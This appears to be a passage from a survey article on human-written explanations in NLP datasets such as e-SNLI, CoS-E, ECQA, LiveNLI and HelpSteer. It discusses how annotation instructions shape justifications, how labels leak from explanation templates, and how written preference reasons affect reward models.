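The explain-first design uses two separately trained networks. One generates an explanation from the two sentences, without access to the label. The other predicts the label from the explanation alone. A second version adds attention to the first network, which lets it draw on individual words of both sentences as it generates the explanation.

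| Design | Label accuracy | BLEU | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent (labels only) | 84.01% | – | – |
| Predict first | 83.96% | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Explain first | 81.59% | 24.14 | 49.8% |
| Explain first, with attention | 81.71% | 27.58 | 64.27% |

The last column comes from grading the first 100 test pairs by hand. For the predict-first model, it covers only the 80 pairs that the model labeled correctly.

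In the predict-first design, training on half a million justifications taught the model to write explanations but left its label accuracy unchanged. The training also made little difference to label accuracy on two NLI datasets the model wasn't trained on. Accuracy was 53.5% with justifications and 53.3% without on SICK-E, and 57.2% with and 57.0% without on MultiNLI. The explanations transferred much worse than the labels. On MultiNLI, only 1.92% of the explanations for correct labels were correct, and most were nonsense or off topic.

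Explaining first produced much better explanations but lowered label accuracy by about two points. However, attention accounts for nearly half of the 30-point improvement in explanations. The team also selected the predict-first model for its label accuracy and the explain-first models for how well they predicted the human text. The order may therefore matter less than it appears to in the table. The sample is also small, with 100 pairs from one training run.

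BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. When Camburu and colleagues compared one human justification with the other two for the same pair, the score was 22.51. The predict-first model almost matched this even though about two thirds of its graded explanations were wrong, and they concluded that BLEU was not a reliable measure for the task. The attention model scored 27.58, so its explanations were more similar to the human justifications than those were to one another. One would expect this if the model had learned to use the most common phrasings.

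Some of its outputs fit that description. In one entailment pair, the premise describes three young men in hoods standing in a quiet street facing the camera, and the hypothesis says that three people wearing hoods pose for a picture. The attention model wrongly predicted neutral. Its explanation began with "Just because" and then repeated almost the entire premise, much like the justifications the team had tried to remove. The version without attention predicted entailment and explained that "three young men are people". That is one of the three arguments required, and probably the easiest, so the explanation was incomplete, as were many of the human-written ones.

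### Reading the label from the justification

The explain-first design can work only if an explanation reveals its label. To check this, Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the label from the human justification alone. It was right 96.83% of the time on the test set, compared with 84% for InferSent, which reads the two sentences instead. The justification predicts the label better than the sentences do because its writer already knew the label.

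A good justification need not reveal the label. Camburu and colleagues give the example of the premise "A woman is in the park". The justification "A woman is a person" is correct whether the hypothesis is "A person is in the park", which the premise entails, or "There is no person in the park", which the premise contradicts. A reader couldn't infer the label from that justification alone. A writer could also justify the contradiction by saying that there can't be "no person in the park" if a woman is there. e-SNLI's writers mostly chose wordings like this one, which reveal the label.

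Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) report in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* that, even after the clean-up, justifications in e-SNLI "largely follow a set of label-specific templates". Writers often used "X implies Y" for entailment, "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" for neutral and "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradiction. The earlier search missed these because X and Y stand for a few words instead of whole sentences.

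The paper calls the templates a natural consequence of the task and of SNLI, and points out that no rule required them. This is partly convincing, because anyone who justifies a neutral label has to say that one thing does not follow from another. *LiTEx* also finds that the reasoning differs by label, with missing information typical of neutral pairs and logical conflict typical of contradictions. So labels would probably be fairly easy to guess from the explanations even if every writer avoided stock phrases.

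The rules for collecting e-SNLI explanations may have made the labels easier to guess from the explanations. Nobody has varied these rules while keeping the rest of the task the same, so their effects can only be inferred. The most likely cause is the requirement to join highlighted words with other words. A writer who has highlighted "child" and "daughter" can link them with "does not imply", and each label has a short link like this. Because writers saw the correct label, they knew which link to use, and the incentive to be brief would have favoured a formula that works for every pair with the same label.

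The effect of asking for self-contained sentences is less clear. A writer who can't assume the reader has seen the pair may spell out how the two sentences are related and so reveal the label. But the team's own example suggests the opposite. The explanation they preferred, "Anyone can knit, not just women", contains no stock phrase, while the one they rejected uses "cannot be inferred", which nearly states that the label is neutral.

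Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) offer indirect evidence in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*. They had four language models write justifications for 840 e-SNLI pairs and instructed them not to reveal or hint at the label. They then added either the model-written or the human justifications to the input of small classifiers during training and testing. The human justifications raised accuracy by about 29 percentage points, and the model-written ones raised it by 8 to 19. Larger language models that were given the justifications without being trained on them gained about 15 points from the human ones but lost accuracy with the model-written ones.

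Revealed labels would be a simple explanation for the difference, though Dhaini and colleagues do not attribute it to them. On their other dataset, where the human text summarises medical evidence, the models' text was slightly more helpful than the human text. But the writers differed as well as the instruction, so the experiment doesn't settle whether revealed labels are the cause. It does show how misleading such gains can be, since a classifier labelling a new pair won't have a justification written by someone who knows the answer.

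Being able to tell the label from an explanation's wording also weakens the case for explaining first. Camburu and colleagues argue that when a model with this design predicts a correct label, there is more reason to trust that it did so for the right reasons. The second network receives only the explanation, but it may predict the label from the phrasing rather than the argument. Suppose the first network responds to the word "sleeping" in the hypothesis, which is common in contradictions, by starting its explanation with "One cannot". The second network can then predict contradiction from those two words alone.

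One of the model's outputs looks like a case of this. The premise describes a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis is about a man eating a sandwich. The model without attention correctly predicted contradiction, but its explanation, "One can not be looking and eating simultaneously", received a score of zero. Later measures of explanation quality, such as leakage-adjusted simulatability, are meant to correct for explanations that give away the label.

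### Opposite claims from the same model

The regular templates made it easy to test whether a model contradicts itself. In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu and colleagues automatically generated statements that conflicted with each explanation the attention model wrote. They deleted "not" or swapped templates, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep". They had to leave out only 2.6% of the test pairs because the explanation contained neither a negation nor a known template. A separate network then kept the premise and proposed a new hypothesis that might lead the model to produce the conflicting statement.

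The search began with 9,824 test pairs and found 540 distinct pairs of conflicting explanations. The team estimates that about 443 pairs involved a realistic hypothesis. In one example, the premise was about a man snowboarding in midair. When the hypothesis was that he is outside in the snow, the model predicted entailment and explained that "Snowboarding is done outside". When the hypothesis was only that he is outside, the model predicted contradiction and explained that "Snowboarding is not done outside".

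Contradictions of this kind seem to be uncommon in ordinary use. The team checked many explanations by hand and found none. When contradictions occur, a reader can't tell from them whether the explanation misreports the decision or the decision was faulty. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the thesis that continued this work, leaves the question open. In the snowboarding example, the claim about the world changed with the label, but the template fit the label each time. This suggests that the model had learned which wording goes with which label more reliably than it had learned the facts.

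### Explanations from the hypothesis alone

Telltale words such as "sleeping" are useful shortcuts for predicting labels. A network given only the hypothesis can get 67% of SNLI's labels right, about twice as many as by guessing. To test whether the same shortcuts help a model explain, Camburu and colleagues trained one network to write explanations from the hypothesis alone and another to predict labels from it. On the first 100 test pairs, 66 labels were correct, but the explanations scored only 6.83 out of 100. They concluded that shortcuts are about ten times less useful for producing correct explanations than correct labels.

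Part of this gap is unrelated to shortcuts. There are only three possible labels but any number of possible explanations, and many justifications mention something in the premise, which the network was not given. The predict-first model provides a fairer comparison because it was given both sentences. On the same 100 pairs, it produced 80 correct labels and scored about 28 points for correct explanations. Access to the premise therefore raised the number of correct labels by about a fifth but quadrupled the explanation score.

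A correct explanation is thus reasonable evidence that a model used the premise when it wrote the explanation, but much weaker evidence of how it chose the label. In the predict-first design, the classifier and the decoder receive the same numbers but work separately. The classifier could react to the word "sleeping" while the decoder compares the two sentences and writes a sensible reason. Grading explanations for correctness cannot reveal this, though a counterfactual test could.

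### GPT-3 against human writers

A model that imitates e-SNLI perfectly would write about as well as the people who wrote the dataset's justifications. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, asked whether that standard is high enough. They showed GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, 8 to 24 labeled examples with justifications, then a new item with its correct label. GPT-3 wrote a justification for that label, as the human writers had done. For 250 items per dataset, three people compared GPT-3's justification with the human one.

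The team ran the comparison twice, first with examples from the dataset and then with examples they had carefully written themselves. Besides e-SNLI, the comparison covered CoS-E and ECQA, two sets of justifications for the same commonsense questions.

| Dataset | Source of the examples | Preferred human text | Tie | Preferred GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Dataset | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% |
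| e-SNLI | Researchers | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% |
| ECQA | Dataset | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% |
| ECQA | Researchers | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% |
| CoS-E | Dataset | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% |
| CoS-E | Researchers | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% |

Replacing a pool of just 115 examples with better ones raised the preference for GPT-3 by 11 to 34 percentage points. With bad examples from CoS-E, GPT-3 reproduced the phrase "rivers flow trough valleys", including the spelling mistake.

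People still preferred e-SNLI's human text more often than not. GPT-3's grammar was better, but raters found that its NLI justifications supported the label less well and added less new information. All three raters accepted only 31.5% of them. e-SNLI's advantage in supporting the label may be closely related to how easily readers can infer the label from the explanation, since wording like "X does not imply Y" makes the label clear. However, raters agreed only weakly, and newer models have long since surpassed GPT-3.

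The results give little reason to treat the human explanations in CoS-E as the target. The case is more mixed for e-SNLI, where the human explanations were better on average than GPT-3's in 2021, but people rated GPT-3's at least as good on half of the items. Matching the human text word for word is therefore a poor test of quality. None of these ratings measure faithfulness. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that GPT-3 could justify answers it would not have chosen about as well as those it would have.

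### Newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly examines how good or useful model-written explanations are, not how they are phrased. It is therefore unclear how often current models reproduce e-SNLI's templates, though some of the results offer indirect evidence.

In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained two models on e-SNLI and tested them on 19 other datasets. Human raters scored explanations for three of these datasets from 0 to 1. T5-Large scored 0.68 whether it was trained on all of e-SNLI or on a filtered selection of 64 items per label. The larger OLMo-7B scored 0.64 with 128 items per label but only 0.41 with the full dataset, the worst result in the study. It scored 0.66 when trained on a full dataset of fact-checking justifications written by GPT-3. Yang and colleagues suspect that OLMo lost some of its more general abilities when it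 was trained on so much e-SNLI text. Overfitting to narrow templates could have caused this, but they did not test for it.

The kind of instruction also affects what prompted models write. *LiTEx* had GPT-4o write justifications for given labels. Describing the eight kinds of reasoning in the prompt, with an example of each, raised the overlap with e-SNLI's human text from 0.27 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Having the model pick out highlights first made no difference. Results for DeepSeek-v3 were broadly the same, but highlights made Llama 3.3's text less like the human text.

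Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, put six e-SNLI examples in the prompts of four models and measured the models' label accuracy. Adding human-written justifications to the examples barely changed average accuracy, which was 72.4% without them and 72.6% with them. Justifications written by OpenAI's o3-mini lowered it to 60.8%.

In another test, Dhaini and colleagues gave each example a human justification from a different e-SNLI item. Accuracy was 10.6 points lower than with matching justifications, whereas the same swap on ECQA had almost no effect. They take the drops in this and similar tests as evidence that the content of a justification has to fit its example. e-SNLI's templates may also explain some of the drop, because a random swap will often attach a "Just because" sentence to an entailment pair, so the wording points to the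 wrong label. Swapping justifications only between items with the same label would show how much of the drop comes from the wording.

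## Explaining a given answer, one's own answer or the rejected answers

e-SNLI had annotators justify labels that others had chosen, and let them ignore the two labels that didn't apply. Some datasets instead have people justify their own answers, and ECQA has them explain why the wrong answers are wrong.

### One question, two instructions

CoS-E and ECQA both take their questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) collected CoS-E by showing workers each question with its correct answer and asking, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" Workers highlighted relevant words in the question and wrote a brief justification based on them.

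In *Explanations for CommonsenseQA* (Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues, 2021), annotators also saw the correct answer, but they had to list at least one fact that supports it and at least one that refutes each of the other options. They then combined these facts into a paragraph.

One question asks where a frisbee in play is likely to be. The options are outside, park, roof, tree and air, and the correct answer is air. The CoS-E justification is "A frisbee floats on air." According to the ECQA paragraph, a frisbee is a disc designed to skim through the air, it can be outside or in a park at any time, and it can be on a roof or in a tree only after play.

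A frisbee in play is usually outside, and often in a park. The CoS-E worker could overlook this, but the ECQA annotator had to address it, and argued that a frisbee nobody is throwing could just as well be in either place. Someone who had to choose an answer before justifying it might have picked "park".

| | CoS-E v1.11 | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| What to write | A brief reason for the correct answer | Facts for the correct answer and against the others, then a paragraph |
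| Writers | Mechanical Turk workers, one per question | In-house annotators at a private firm |
| Checks | Browser checks and a filter for stock phrases | The firm's quality team, plus random checks by the researchers |
| Average length | 9 tokens | 64 tokens |

The instruction accounts for some of the difference. ECQA has 6.3 facts per question on average, and 4.3 of them are about wrong answers, which the CoS-E instruction never mentioned. Some CoS-E workers ruled out wrong answers anyway, and Rajani and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the questions are hard even for people.

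Justifications can also vary a lot in length under the same instruction. Rajani and colleagues describe a single procedure for both versions of CoS-E, yet ECQA's justifications are seven times as long as those in one version and four times as long as those in the other. Justifications in the earlier version, which has questions with three options instead of five, average 16 tokens. Careless workers are one possible reason that one version has shorter justifications.

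Aggarwal and colleagues had three judges compare ECQA with CoS-E on 100 questions. The judges preferred ECQA overall in 92% of comparisons and CoS-E in 0.3%. They also found ECQA less redundant in 76% of comparisons, despite its length. However, their criteria included completeness and the refutation of wrong answers, which only ECQA's annotators had been told to aim for. Refuting wrong answers also seems harder than supporting the right one. In a separate rating of ECQA alone, 83% of the sets of supporting facts received full marks, compared with 67% of the sets of refuting facts.

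### Reasons for an answer of one's own

Jiang and colleagues built LiveNLI, the source of the sentence pair about winter and summer. It has 1,415 justifications for 122 NLI items. Annotators chose one or more labels, then responded to the prompt "Explain, in a few sentences, why you chose your answer." They had to write at least ten words, add new information and refer to specific parts of the sentences. The instructions also told them to avoid "Just because X doesn't mean Y", a common phrase in e-SNLI, and to describe when X would not mean Y.

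In one item, the premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos in arguing that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The hypothesis is that he has a very large following among pundits because of this stance. Two annotators chose neutral. One pointed out that a majority can be small, for example, two pundits out of three. The other thought that pundits might follow him for some other reason.

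The first objection is about the size of the following, and the second is about its cause. Some annotators who chose different labels were divided in the same way. One who chose entailment argued that "most pundits" could mean a very large following. Another, who chose contradiction, accepted that the following might be large but doubted that a single issue could have won it overnight. They disagreed about the label partly because they interpreted the hypothesis as different claims.

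Jiang and colleagues found such differences over the main point in 28 of the 122 items. In 16 cases, equivalent to about 13% of the items, annotators gave the same label for clearly different reasons. The team chose 110 of the items because there had been earlier disagreement over their labels, so these rates are probably higher than usual.

The other 12 had unanimous labels in the original dataset, but their labels varied in LiveNLI too. In one item, the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see some wax models in a museum. All the original annotators labeled it neutral, while in LiveNLI neutral received 73% of the weight and entailment 23%. One person chose both entailment and contradiction, reasoning that a museum could hardly stay open without thousands of visitors, but that a big museum might have more interesting attractions.

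People who choose their own answers can also make mistakes. Six justifications in LiveNLI show that their writers had misread the sentences. Labels alone would not have revealed these mistakes.

For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had the same five people judge the hypotheses from 225 items that SNLI labels neutral, first against the image caption that SNLI uses as the premise and later against the original photograph. Each time, the annotators chose a label, gave "a short explanation for why you chose your label" and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

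The photographs did not reduce disagreement overall. In one item, the caption is "A man, a gun, and a dog" and the hypothesis is that a hunter is posing with his dog. With only the caption, all five annotators labeled the hypothesis neutral, since the caption doesn't say whether the man is a hunter, is posing or owns the dog. After they saw the photograph, two stayed with neutral, two chose contradiction because the man is shooting, not posing, and one chose entailment because the man is hunting.

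Riedler and colleagues compared each annotator's two justifications for the 170 items where the amount or pattern of disagreement changed. In 391 pairs, the label stayed the same and the reasons were clear enough to compare. The annotator gave a new reason in 157 of these pairs (40%). One researcher sorted all the pairs, but a second agreed on 89% of a sample. The share of new reasons may be different for the 55 items the team left out.

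Annotators who disagreed were not necessarily guessing, since their confidence still averaged about 4.7 out of 6 when they split three to two. In one item, five annotators judged whether a dog playing with a football is happy, and all five kept their labels when they saw the photograph instead of the caption. Two took play as a sign of happiness, while the other three thought it hard to tell whether a dog is happy.

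Examples of this kind did not help GPT-3 predict people's disagreements. Jiang and colleagues put 11 LiveNLI items in its prompt and asked which labels people would choose for a new pair. Its predicted set was exactly right 25% of the time, whether it produced labels alone or labels followed by explanations, and 20% of the time when the explanations came first. For the item about pundits, its explanations dealt only with the size of the following.

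### What a justification does for a model's answers

Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, proposed judging justifications by how much they help a model answer correctly. They compared two settings: the model sees either the question alone or the question with its human justification. Let A(t, u) be the accuracy of a model fine-tuned in setting t and tested in setting u, where 0 means without justifications and J means with them. Their measure is

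Treu = [A(J, J) − A(0, 0)] + [A(0, J) − A(0, 0)].

The first bracket is the gain for a model trained with justifications. The second is the gain for a model that receives them only at test time. Earlier work used only the second. The total can range from −2 to 2.

Yao and colleagues applied the measure to five datasets and two language models, T5 and BART. In one dataset, ComVE, the task is to identify which of two sentences goes against common sense. The accuracy columns are for T5.

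| Dataset | A(0, 0) | A(0, J) | A(J, J) | Treu, T5 | Treu, BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2% | 74.6% | 98.9% | 0.591 | 0.483 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 60.8% | 61.0% | 80.3% | 0.197 | 0.263 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 69.5% | 64.5% | 87.8% | 0.133 | 0.252 |
| e-SNLI | 90.7% | 67.6% | 98.1% | −0.157 | −0.140 |
| ComVE | 88.0% | 52.7% | 94.9% | −0.284 | −0.164 |

Both models rank the datasets in the same order, with ECQA far ahead. Yao and colleagues conclude that even CoS-E, which people rate poorly, is useful to a model.

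But, as with e-SNLI, the model reads text written by someone who knew the correct answer. ECQA's annotators had to support that answer and refute every other one, so their paragraphs almost always reveal it. The CoS-E instruction had a similar but weaker effect. Rajani and colleagues found that BERT answered 63.8% of questions correctly from the question alone, and 89.8% when it had the human justification in both training and testing. With the justification but without the question, it still answered 84.5% correctly. They call testing with human justifications unfair and treat the results as an upper limit. A high Treu score may therefore mean mainly that the instruction led writers to reveal the answer.

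The ranking also depends on how hard each dataset is without justifications, since T5 could gain at most 9.3 points on e-SNLI but 42.8 on ECQA. Training and testing with justifications removes 97% of errors on ECQA, 80% on e-SNLI, 60% on CoS-E v1.0, 57% on ComVE and 50% on CoS-E v1.11. Ranked by the share of errors removed, e-SNLI moves from fourth place to second.

e-SNLI's negative score comes from the second bracket. For models trained without justifications, adding them at test time cut accuracy on neutral pairs by more than 40%. Yao and colleagues suspect that negation confused the models, and advise writers to avoid counterexamples and state relations precisely. ECQA complicates this advice, because about two thirds of its facts refute something, yet its justifications helped T5 by 17 points even when T5 had not trained with them. Yao and colleagues point out that the negations in ECQA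 mostly concern wrong options. If that is the reason, the instruction to refute each option may have produced negations that are easier for models to use than "doesn't mean". However, BART gained only one point, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Yao and colleagues also trained T5 to write a justification along with its answer, as a deployed model would have to. Accuracy fell from 69.5% to 64.6% on CoS-E v1.0 and from 57.2% to 51.3% on ECQA. The fuller justifications did not lead to better answers, though the experiment was preliminary and used one model per setting. Models trained with justifications in the input also did worse than ordinary models when the justifications were removed, which suggests they had learned to depend on them.

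Rajani and colleagues had more success. BERT reached 65.5% when it had CoS-E's justifications only during training, a gain of less than two points. It reached 72.6% in an explain-first design, in which OpenAI's original GPT learned from CoS-E to write explanations and BERT read them along with the question. Part of this larger gain may come from knowledge that GPT already had rather than from the justifications.

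### Justifications and superficial cues

Accuracy could also rise or fall for the wrong reasons. In *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?*, Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on justifications weakens shortcuts such as associating the word "sleeping" with contradiction. They fine-tuned some models to output only a label and others to output a label followed by "because" and a human-written reason. Because the second group outputs the label before the reason, any improvement in its labels has to come from the training.

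For T5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, adding justifications raised accuracy on e-SNLI from 91.7% to 95.1%. On SNLI Hard, which contains only items that a model couldn't solve from the hypothesis alone, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 89.7%. The most telling gain, from 69.6% to 83.0%, came on pairs in which people had rewritten the premise so that the correct label changed. A model that reacts to a word in the hypothesis will tend to give the old label for these pairs. The larger T0, which the team trained with smaller batches and shorter texts, improved on them only from 66.5% to 69.2%.

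Results were mixed on HANS, a dataset designed to detect shortcuts such as predicting entailment whenever the two sentences share many words. On two of its three parts, T5-3B's scores fell from 46.3% to 30.3% and from 38.6% to 17.1%, while T0's rose from 20.5% to 37.9% and from 24.3% to 53.9%. Training on justifications may weaken one shortcut while leaving another in place or strengthening it.

Kavumba and colleagues put more weight on another test, in which they trained T0 on hypotheses without premises. Its accuracy was 63.7% when trained on labels only and 33.1%, no better than chance, when trained with justifications. They conclude that the model trained with justifications had not learned to use the cues. But a model trained to justify labels from premises it isn't given may fail to learn the task. A similar failure occurred in a related experiment, where accuracy dropped to zero when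 the team replaced the justifications with random words. Guessing would get a third of the labels right, so the model had probably stopped producing usable labels.

The same experiment does show that the content of the reasons matters. Unrelated book sentences on similar topics lowered accuracy to 59.1%, compared with 88.4% for no justifications and 91.6% for the real ones. However, the experiment compares sensible reasons with irrelevant text, not one sensible instruction with another.

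These gains seem inconsistent with other results. Camburu's predict-first model learned from e-SNLI's justifications without becoming more accurate, and the T5 model that Yao and colleagues trained to write justifications became less accurate on commonsense questions. Camburu's model used separate parts for the label and the explanation, which might explain why the explanations had so little influence on the label. That can't explain T5's lower accuracy, because T5 wrote both as one text. Model size can't explain it either, because even a T5 with 60 million parameters improved on e-SNLI, from 82.4% to 88.8%. The task may matter more, since an NLI justification usually connects two sentences in the model's input, while a commonsense question often needs a fact that the model may not have learned.

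### The instruction and the person who follows it

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the instruction. ECQA also differs from CoS-E in who wrote the explanations, how they were checked and how long they are, and both datasets use a different task from e-SNLI. No published study seems to have randomly assigned people different free-text instructions for the same items and then trained identical models on each group's explanations.

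Such a study would have to pay people for their time, because refuting four options takes longer than supporting one, and a flat fee would encourage people to rush. It would also need a group that writes long justifications of the correct answer alone, to separate the effect of refutation from the effect of length. Finally, it would have to test the models without human justifications in the input, because otherwise the instruction whose justifications reveal the most answers would score best.

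Justifications also differ by writer. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* studied four annotators who labeled and justified the same NLI pairs. They all had the same task, so differences between their habits can't come from the instructions. A classifier identified the writer from a single label and justification 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. With groups of 50 from the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time. For both figures, the researchers had removed some of the sentence pair's content from the text representations.

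The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on each annotator's work. The copies chose their annotator's label 63.8% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the best prompting method. Training on one person's annotations changed the model's decisions as well as its wording, but the change in decisions could be due to that person's labels, which were included in the training data.

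In a further step, the researchers trained each copy to prefer its own annotator's response over another annotator's response to the same pair. They used only cases where both annotators had chosen the same label, so the main difference left to learn was in the reasons. The classifier's average confidence that a group of explanations came from the intended annotator rose from 0.845 to 0.867, while agreement on labels fell from 63.8% to 62.7%. For Llama 3.2, confidence rose from 0.909 to 0.924 and label agreement stayed at 51.2%. The changes are small, but they suggest that training on differences between reasons can make explanations more distinctive without improving the match in decisions.

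The study can't show how much the models learned from the shared instruction. A habit common to all four annotators might come from the instruction, the task or ordinary English, and it doesn't help a classifier tell them apart. A model trained on text by many writers should pick up such shared habits more readily than any one person's quirks, provided that the writers are evenly mixed. In ECQA they were not, because one annotator handled all the questions about a given concept. A model trained on ECQA could therefore learn one person's way of arguing as the way to reason about that concept.

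## Written reasons for preferring one response to another

An NLI label such as "neutral" is a claim that a justification can support, whereas a preference between two chatbot responses indicates only that one is better, and many different reasons can fit the same choice. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other, more than twice as long, quotes the two unknown words and asks for more context. An annotator judged the longer response slightly better.

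The annotator's written reason for preferring the longer response was about tone, though the choice alone might suggest a wish for more detail. The shorter response came across as "a little snarky", and its request for English seemed dismissive. A reward model trained on such pairs will favour long answers, including rude ones, if it learns to reward detail instead of a considerate tone.

Bell and colleagues assume that the written reason for a preference is the actual reason for it. This is plausible in their case but hard to check, and most uses of preference justifications rely on the same assumption.

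### How annotators wrote their reasons

The example comes from HelpSteer2, a dataset for which NVIDIA published preferences and written reasons in 2024 as *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators first rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then picked one of six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and explained their choice in writing. They could reject both responses as invalid but not call a tie. Three to five people judged each pair.

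Annotators were supposed to judge responses first on how well they followed the user's instructions, then on correctness, formatting and clarity. If two responses were otherwise tied, annotators were supposed to prefer the shorter one. The guidelines gave little advice on how to write the reason for a preference, except to refer to the responses as "@Response 1" and "@Response 2". Annotators also saw worked examples, including one in which an answer about photosynthesis was preferred for its style, formatting and additional facts.

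The team then cleaned the text. It split each justification into a verdict sentence and an elaboration, cut lead-ins such as "Therefore", and removed verdicts that appeared twice. It also dropped the 7.6% of justifications that contained no verdict sentence. Some of these described the two responses as equally good, an option the form did not offer. Dropping them removed some of the clearest signs that annotators who were forced to choose had little preference.

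Much of the disagreement between annotators was similarly removed. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.49 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.88 after the team kept only the three most similar judgments per pair and removed pairs with a wide spread or no clear winner. The team's main set of justifications leaves out dissenters' reasons because each justification was picked at random from the annotators who agreed with the overall verdict.

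### Reward models with and without the reasons

The same team trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to judge responses in several ways. Some versions learned to predict the helpfulness ratings. Others learned from the choices, with a penalty that takes the strength of the preference into account:

L = −m log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where r is the score of a response and m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A third kind read both responses and imitated the human text, writing the elaboration first and the verdict last.

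The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better. Chat-Hard contains difficult comparisons from general conversation, and Reasoning contains mathematics and code.

| What the model learned to produce | Overall | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score, from helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 95.8 |
| A score, from weighted choices | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |
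| A score, from ratings and then weighted choices | 93.7 | 85.7 | 96.7 |
| A full justification ending in a verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| The verdict sentence only | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Only which response is better | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| Nothing (the original model, prompted to judge) | 84.0 | 70.2 | 86.0 |

A further adjustment raised the best model, which had learned from numbers alone, to 94.1, the top score at the time. Models that imitated the full justifications did worse overall than models that only named the better response. *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests that a model may learn why one response is better more effectively by working it out itself than from human explanations.

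The results by category are less discouraging. On Chat-Hard, the category closest to the training data, full justifications did slightly better than bare verdicts. They fell behind mainly on mathematics and code, and HelpSteer2 had left out coding prompts. Reasons that people write about ordinary chat may be a poor guide to judging a proof. The team also used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each model to report, so a gap of two points may not mean much. It warned that a larger dataset or more structured guidance for annotators could change the result.

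*HelpSteer3-Preference* provided both in 2025, with more than 40,000 pairs and much stricter rules. Each justification was limited to one or two sentences and had to open with a set phrase such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2". The rules banned first-person statements, lists and vague remarks. RewardBench had become too easy, with top models scoring above 95%, and it contained clues to the correct answer, such as different answer formats for right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The team therefore switched to two harder tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

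It did not train a model to imitate the new justifications. Instead, its generative reward models write their own analysis of the responses and then give scores. Reinforcement learning rewards them according to

R = −100·I − (|p₁ − h₁| + |p₂ − h₂| + |q − g|),

where I is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise, p₁ and p₂ are the predicted helpfulness scores, h₁ and h₂ are the human ones, and q and g are the predicted and human preference on a six-point scale. The human reasons appear nowhere in the formula. A model can write any analysis it likes if the numbers come out right.

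Generative models, which write a reason before judging, did better than models that only output a score. The best accuracies were 84.2% against 82.4% on RM-Bench and 75.1% against 73.7% on JudgeBench. Even on the older HelpSteer2 data, a generative model beat a score-only one by 81.7% to 77.3% on RM-Bench and by 72.0% to 68.6% on JudgeBench. So writing a reason before judging can help, even though imitating human reasons had not. However, the generative models started from a different base model that was already trained to reason, and they also learned from the helpfulness ratings. A generative model that started from an ordinary Llama model reached only 53.4% on JudgeBench, barely above chance. Generative models also need over 100 times as much computation per judgment.

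Human reasons can still help where choices alone are ambiguous, as in the robot experiments with the red cup. A benchmark of clear-cut pairs is poorly suited to measuring that benefit, because a model can often pick the better response without having learned which of the response's qualities mattered.

### Recovering principles from choices

Researchers can also use preference data to find out what the annotators wanted. Inverse constitutional AI, which Arduin Findeis and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to summarise a set of choices as a short list of principles. A language model looks at sample pairs and proposes principles that would explain each choice. The method groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, and has a model check how well each principle predicts the choices in the data. The principles that predict best form a constitution. The researchers test the constitution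 by having a model use it to predict choices the model has not seen.

The model has to guess the reasons, so for the message about the glooben it might well propose "give more detail". Bell and colleagues start from the annotators' written reasons instead. A model rewrites each reason from HelpSteer2 as a general principle, and the method groups similar principles and summarises the five most central ones in each group. It then scores each summary as

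score = correct predictions / (pairs to which the principle applies + 9).

Adding 9 to the denominator lowers scores most for principles that rarely apply. A principle that applies to three pairs and is right every time scores 3/12, or 0.25, while one that applies to 100 pairs and is right on about 70 of them scores about 0.64.

Only five of the ten principles in the final constitution come from this procedure. The other five come from PRISM, a survey in which people described how AI should behave in general. Bell and colleagues added them because people who compare ordinary responses rarely have reason to mention safety or fairness. In their keyword count, words about fairness appeared in 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons and 11.5% of the PRISM statements. Words about tone appeared in 3.6% of the reasons and 25.5% of the statements, so the annotator who objected to snark was unusual.

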